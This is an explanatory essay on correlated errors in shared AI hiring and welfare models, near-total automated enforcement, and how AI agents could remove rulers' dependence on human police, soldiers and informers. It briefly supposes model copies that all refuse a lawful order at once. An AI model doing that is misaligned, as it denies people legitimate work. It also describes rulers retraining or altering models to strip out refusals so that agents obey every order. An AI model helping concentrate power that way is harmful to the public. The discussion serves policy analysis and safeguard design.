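A Houston teacher with a wrong score could apply to a school district that did not use the secret formula. If every district bought the same software, she would face the same mistake in each one. As AI agents take over more decisions about jobs, benefits and policing, they may start to make the same errors. Operators may also become able to catch almost every breach of a rule, which would change how laws work and how much rulers depend on other people.

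### When every institution makes the same mistake

Suppose ten institutions each reject 5% of the people they should accept. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given deserving person is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. If they all use the same model and data, the chance can approach 5%. The table works this out for a million deserving people who each apply to all ten.

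| | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections in total | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| People wrongly rejected at least once | about 401,000 | 50,000 |
| People wrongly rejected by all ten | almost certainly none | 50,000 |

Sharing a model doesn't increase the number of wrong decisions here, but it concentrates them on fewer people. That is much worse for someone who needs only one acceptance, such as a job applicant. Penalties are different, because a single false accusation can do serious harm. Ten independent fraud checks would wrongly accuse about 401,000 people at least once. One shared model would wrongly accuse only 50,000, but each of them would face ten accusations that seemed to confirm one another.

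*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.2 million job applications that the software company pymetrics screened for 156 employers. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position decided whether to recommend them. Pymetrics reused the game results for up to 330 days, so one bad session could affect many applications. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them, and among those who applied to ten, 4% were recommended for none. If each position had rejected applicants independently at the average rate of 41.8%, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%.

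The shared vendor may not have caused all of this excess, because independent employers would also tend to reject the weakest applicants. Bommasani and colleagues compare their data with an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, and the rejections matched what independent decisions would produce. But the invented applicants were about equally appealing, so employers had much less reason to reject the same ones.

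When Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But applicants who applied only within the range of jobs that similar people sought would have needed 25 applications to cut their risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

Models bought from different companies may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. In a simulated job market, 20 firms hiring for the same job each picked a model at random and interviewed the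 quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Some of the 20% were presumably unsuited to the job.

Training can make models agree more. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten models choose repeatedly between pairs of invented candidates. At least nine of the ten models usually turned down the same 5.6% of candidates before the later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions, and the same 17.3% afterwards. Most of the rise came from greater agreement about qualifications, which employers would welcome. But the trained models also favoured younger people more. At least nine of them turned down 20.1% of candidates aged 45 or over, compared with 14.5% aged 35 or under.

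*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) replies that sharing an algorithm need not exclude more people. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will not get one whether or not the employers share a ranking, and a runner-up at one firm may come top at the next. Hedden and Raghavan add that bias may be easier to find and fix in one shared algorithm than in many different ones.

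They accept that the result changes if each institution takes everyone above a fixed score. Benefit offices and fraud investigators mostly work that way, since one person's valid claim doesn't use up another's. The reply is therefore stronger for hiring than for government. Even in hiring, a shared ranking could leave the same ten people without work year after year. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a shared algorithm can also make hiring worse overall, even when it is the most accurate choice for any one employer.

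The philosopher Kathleen Creel favours having each firm add some randomness to its screening, according to Hedden and Raghavan. If each of ten institutions sent a random 10% of the people it rejected to a human reviewer, someone wrongly rejected by all ten would have a 65% chance of getting at least one human review.

### How a label could spread through a government

Errors can also pass from one agent to another. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov imagine a welfare state in which several agencies' agents process claims and exchange information. They know of no government that uses such a network for welfare.

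In the scenario, one agency's agent rates a woman as high risk, perhaps because of her postcode. It sends the label to other agencies without the data behind it or its error rate, and their agents treat it as a fact about her, like her age. Some also rate her themselves, but they use similar data and methods, so they reach the same answer and count it as confirmation. She faces more checks and delays. If she gives up and claims less, the system may conclude that she needs less help. Together, the agencies have given her something close to a social score, though nobody designed one.

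When one agency copies another's flag, the copy is easy to mistake for independent confirmation. In the earlier example of a rare offence, a second, independent test raised the share of correct accusations from about 15% to 77%. A copied flag leaves that share at about 15%, even though the file now shows two agencies in agreement.

Extra checks can also uncover more breaches, which then seem to justify the checks. Suppose 5% of people break a rule in each of two districts, and inspectors check 1,000 people in one and 100 in the other. They will record about 50 breaches in the first district and 5 in the second, and a model that learns from the totals will treat the first as ten times worse.

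Parts of the scenario have already happened without AI agents. SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to look for fraud, could pass its risk reports to several agencies, and the authorities used it only in poor neighbourhoods. A court stopped it in 2020. The Dutch tax authority also kept a secret list of about 270,000 people with signs of possible fraud, and the privacy regulator fined it €3.7 million in 2022 for doing so. The evidence is weaker for the later steps, in which agents develop shared norms about whom to distrust, because it comes mainly from experiments with artificial groups of agents.

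### The case for catching almost everyone

Nick Bostrom argues that near-total enforcement would be necessary if a highly destructive weapon became easy to make. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that would probably destroy any civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and a large industrial effort. If people could make them from glass, metal and batteries, and one person in a million was willing to use them, thousands of people could each destroy a city. The threat of prison would not deter them all, so a state could survive only if it detected and stopped their preparations almost every time.

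Bostrom illustrates this with a "freedom tag", a device that everyone would wear around their neck. Its cameras and microphones would send a continuous feed to software, which would alert an officer to anything suspicious, and the officer could then speak to the wearer or send the police. In 2019 he estimated that the system would cost $140 per person a year, for a total of less than 1% of world output. For today's population of about 8.2 billion, the total would be about $1.15 trillion a year. Software can already read everything a person says each day for far less than $140 a year, but the tag would also need continuous video. Since a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning, governments might have to build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off.

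Bostrom warns that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and he does not conclude that governments should adopt one. His argument covers only acts that almost everyone strongly condemns, so it does not support perfect enforcement of attendance rules or parking laws.

The tag would also have to be extremely accurate. If one person in a million were a plotter, there would be 8,200 plotters among 8.2 billion people, and a system that caught 99% of them would miss 82. If it also wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would accuse 8.2 million innocent people, about a thousand for every plotter. Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for each plotter. Even that would require a false-positive rate of about one in 10,000. Watching only certain laboratories and suppliers would cause far fewer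 false alarms, but it would fail if the ingredients were in every kitchen.

A more everyday argument is that software would apply the law more evenly than police officers do. Felipe Goncalves and Steven Mello found in *A Few Bad Apples?* (2021) that Florida highway patrol officers were less likely to discount speeding tickets for minority drivers than for white drivers. Wenfei Xu and colleagues (2024) compared camera tickets with police stops in Chicago. On roads where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers received about 54% of the camera tickets but made up about 70% of the police stops.

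Cameras can still burden some groups more than others. ProPublica reported in 2022 that households in Chicago's mostly Black and Hispanic postcodes had received camera tickets at about twice the rate of those in white areas. A flat fine also hurts a poor driver more than a rich one. But a city can more easily redesign a road or link fines to income than change the private judgement of thousands of officers.

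### The case for imperfect enforcement

Officers also use their discretion well. Lawmakers can't foresee every case, so they may set a speed limit without an exception for a father driving a choking child to hospital, and rely on an officer to excuse him. Full enforcement would make many penalties harsher than lawmakers intended, as in the earlier example of the $500 fine.

Supporters of full enforcement can reply that a language model could take the father's explanation into account, and that lawmakers could reduce the fines. This reply works only if lawmakers revise the rules before the agents start enforcing them. Relying on the model's discretion also means that whoever writes the agent's instructions could control all the discretion that thousands of officers used to share.

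People who break a law can also show others that it is a bad one. In a 2013 essay, the cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike argued that Americans could hardly have come to support same-sex marriage if the police had perfectly enforced the old laws against gay sex, because few voters would have seen a same-sex relationship. On this view, the majority can learn that a law should change only if some people can break it without being caught.

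Defenders of enforcement can answer that people may campaign against a law while obeying it, and that open protest doesn't depend on escaping punishment. Rosa Parks's arrest in 1955 for refusing to give up her bus seat helped start the Montgomery bus boycott. This is a good answer if the system only punishes people after they break the law. But if software had predicted that Parks would refuse and kept her off the bus, there would have been no arrest to protest about. And a trial could not have given gay couples the years of privacy they needed. Patchy enforcement also protects drunk drivers and violent husbands, however, so the argument for it is more convincing when a law forbids private, consensual conduct than when it forbids hurting people.

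A further objection draws on *Republicanism* (1997), in which the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are free if nobody has arbitrary power to interfere in their lives. On this view, a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because he could start at any time and the slave must stay in his favour. By the same reasoning, an operator that could punish anyone at will would reduce everyone's freedom, even if it punished nobody.

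Supporters of enforcement can use Pettit's theory too. A woman is less at her husband's mercy if he knows the police will stop him from hitting her. Pettit also holds that a state does not dominate its citizens if they share control over its power and can contest its decisions. Near-total enforcement might therefore be compatible with freedom, but only if the public could still control the people who run it.

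### Why rulers have needed other people

Rulers have always needed many people to watch and punish for them. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff and 180,000 informers, together roughly one for every 60 people in the country. Hannah Arendt wrote that "No government exclusively based on the means of violence has ever existed" (quoted in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics*, 2013). She argued that even a ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers, and that only robot soldiers could change this.

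The police, soldiers and officials who enforce a ruler's orders can refuse. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig while police and troops stood ready, and local officials decided not to use force. The Berlin Wall fell a month later. Enforcers and officials can also overthrow the ruler. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders overthrew 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed 32.

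*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains how AI could weaken the check that police and soldiers place on a government. A government that antagonises them, or does too much harm to the communities they come from, risks having them refuse orders. If AI does their work, the government has less to fear from such refusals. It might also use AI to predict and stop protests before they put any pressure on it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the extreme case, a dictator with robot soldiers and police that obey every order. AI can replace informers much sooner than riot police, because software can already read messages and listen to calls, but arresting a crowd still takes people.

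Developers could try to make the agents refuse some orders. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) notes that people often expect human subordinates to question or override illegal orders, but expresses doubt that the AI of the time could make such judgements. *Claude's constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out the values that Anthropic wants its model to have. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the constitution compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, and says that Claude should not help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately.

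A ruler could avoid this safeguard by training a different model, or by altering a publicly downloadable one so that it no longer refuses. Copies of a model also tend to make the same decisions. If 10,000 soldiers are ordered to fire on a crowd, some will probably refuse, and their refusal may encourage others, whereas 10,000 copies of one model might all obey. The copies might also all refuse a lawful order at once.

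### Technical failure, evasion and rivalry

Mistakes and dependence on staff could keep a ruler from gaining total control. A system that covered most of life would make many mistakes, and Luna could not even keep track of lateness in one small shop. The ruler would also need engineers and data centre staff. Even several thousand of them would be far fewer than the Stasi's 270,000 staff and informers, and easier to watch and reward. But each might have more power than an informer did, since one engineer with the right access could disable thousands of cameras.

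People would also try to use their own agents to evade the system. In the scenario that Darius and colleagues describe, citizens' agents learn how to word claims, and spread loopholes until the authorities close them. Wealthier people can keep their agents' data separate from the state, but people who rely on benefits must hand over much of theirs. Evasion might therefore make the system less reliable while doing little to help the people the system treats worst.

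Rivalry between institutions may offer better protection. Agencies often guard their own records, and courts can overrule ministers. Even China's social credit records remain spread across separate systems. Rivalry between countries could have the opposite effect, because an army that keeps people in charge may fear losing to one that doesn't. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that each country might therefore insist that its adversaries keep their forces under human control.

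The 2026 paper also credits human control with preventing nuclear war, which sometimes required disobedience, and asks whether military AI could allow such disobedience. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a computer warning of American missiles was false and reported it as a malfunction. A treaty to keep such decisions with people would be hard to verify, because inspectors could not easily tell whether an officer was making the decision or just approving the one made by software.

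### Dividing the power

Many constitutions give lawmaking, policing and judging to different bodies, and operators could divide the work of AI agents similarly. At a warehouse, one system could log when a worker arrives. A separate organisation, with access to her messages, could decide whether she broke a rule, and a manager who answers to neither could set the penalty. Bostrom suggests a related safeguard for surveillance, which would require several independent parties to give permission before the system could operate.

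Separation achieves little if every body relies on the same model. Suppose two checks each wrongly flag 5% of innocent people. If their errors are independent, both will flag only 0.25%. If the second check repeats 60% of the first one's mistakes, both will flag 3%, or twelve times as many. The 60% comes from the multiple-choice tests, so the real figure could be quite different. The bodies therefore need different evidence as well as different software, but *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) notes that few decision-makers can afford to build their own systems.

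An auditor could check how independent the decisions are. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes dividing the share of people whom every institution fails by the share expected if the institutions decided independently. The rough figures above give a ratio of a little over 3 for pymetrics applicants who tried four positions, compared with the 1 expected from independent decisions.

Limits on combining records would make it harder for a mistake to spread. A 1988 American law generally requires federal agencies to verify the results of certain computer matches, and to notify the person, before cutting a benefit. Governments can weaken such limits, as President Trump did in March 2025 when he ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records. But combining records can also protect people. It would have protected Robodebt victims if the software had checked when they lost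 their jobs. A more precise rule would let agencies share evidence but not conclusions, so the tax office could see the document that raised suspicion but would have to judge it for itself.

People could also have their own agents to check decisions against the rules, collect evidence and draft appeals, which would help the many people who never challenge a mistake. These agents would need to be bound to act in their users' interests, and public funding might be necessary so that the best ones don't go only to the rich. Agencies would also need more reviewers. In the Medicare example, appeals against every refusal would have meant more than eight times as many cases. If agencies used software to answer them all, people might get faster replies but not a better hearing.

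The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and colleagues start from the idea that law depends on ordinary people's willingness to help enforce it, for instance by refusing to do business with a firm that ignores court orders. If agents take over those dealings and disregard such conduct, the firm loses a reason to obey. Hadfield and colleagues therefore want agents to be able to work out what a community currently treats as wrong and help enforce it.

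One proposal is to create new public or voluntary bodies to guide the agents. Citizens' assemblies, juries or expert panels would write standards and produce training examples, and agents could consult them about unclear cases while working. AI developers would not choose the members. In one example, an elected official urges a retailer's purchasing agent to drop a supplier who opposed his re-election. A retailers' association could set a standard that tells its members' agents to ignore such pressure. This would preserve some of the protection people provide when they refuse to cooperate with an abuse of power.

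The proposal is a research agenda, and nobody has tested it at scale. It could also recreate the problem of shared errors. If millions of agents consulted the same body and it wrongly classified a supplier as a lawbreaker, the supplier could lose every customer within hours, without a trial. Human boycotts are slower and less complete, which leaves time to correct a mistake. The body could reduce this danger by hearing the supplier's case before classifying it, and by making each classification expire unless a new panel renewed it.
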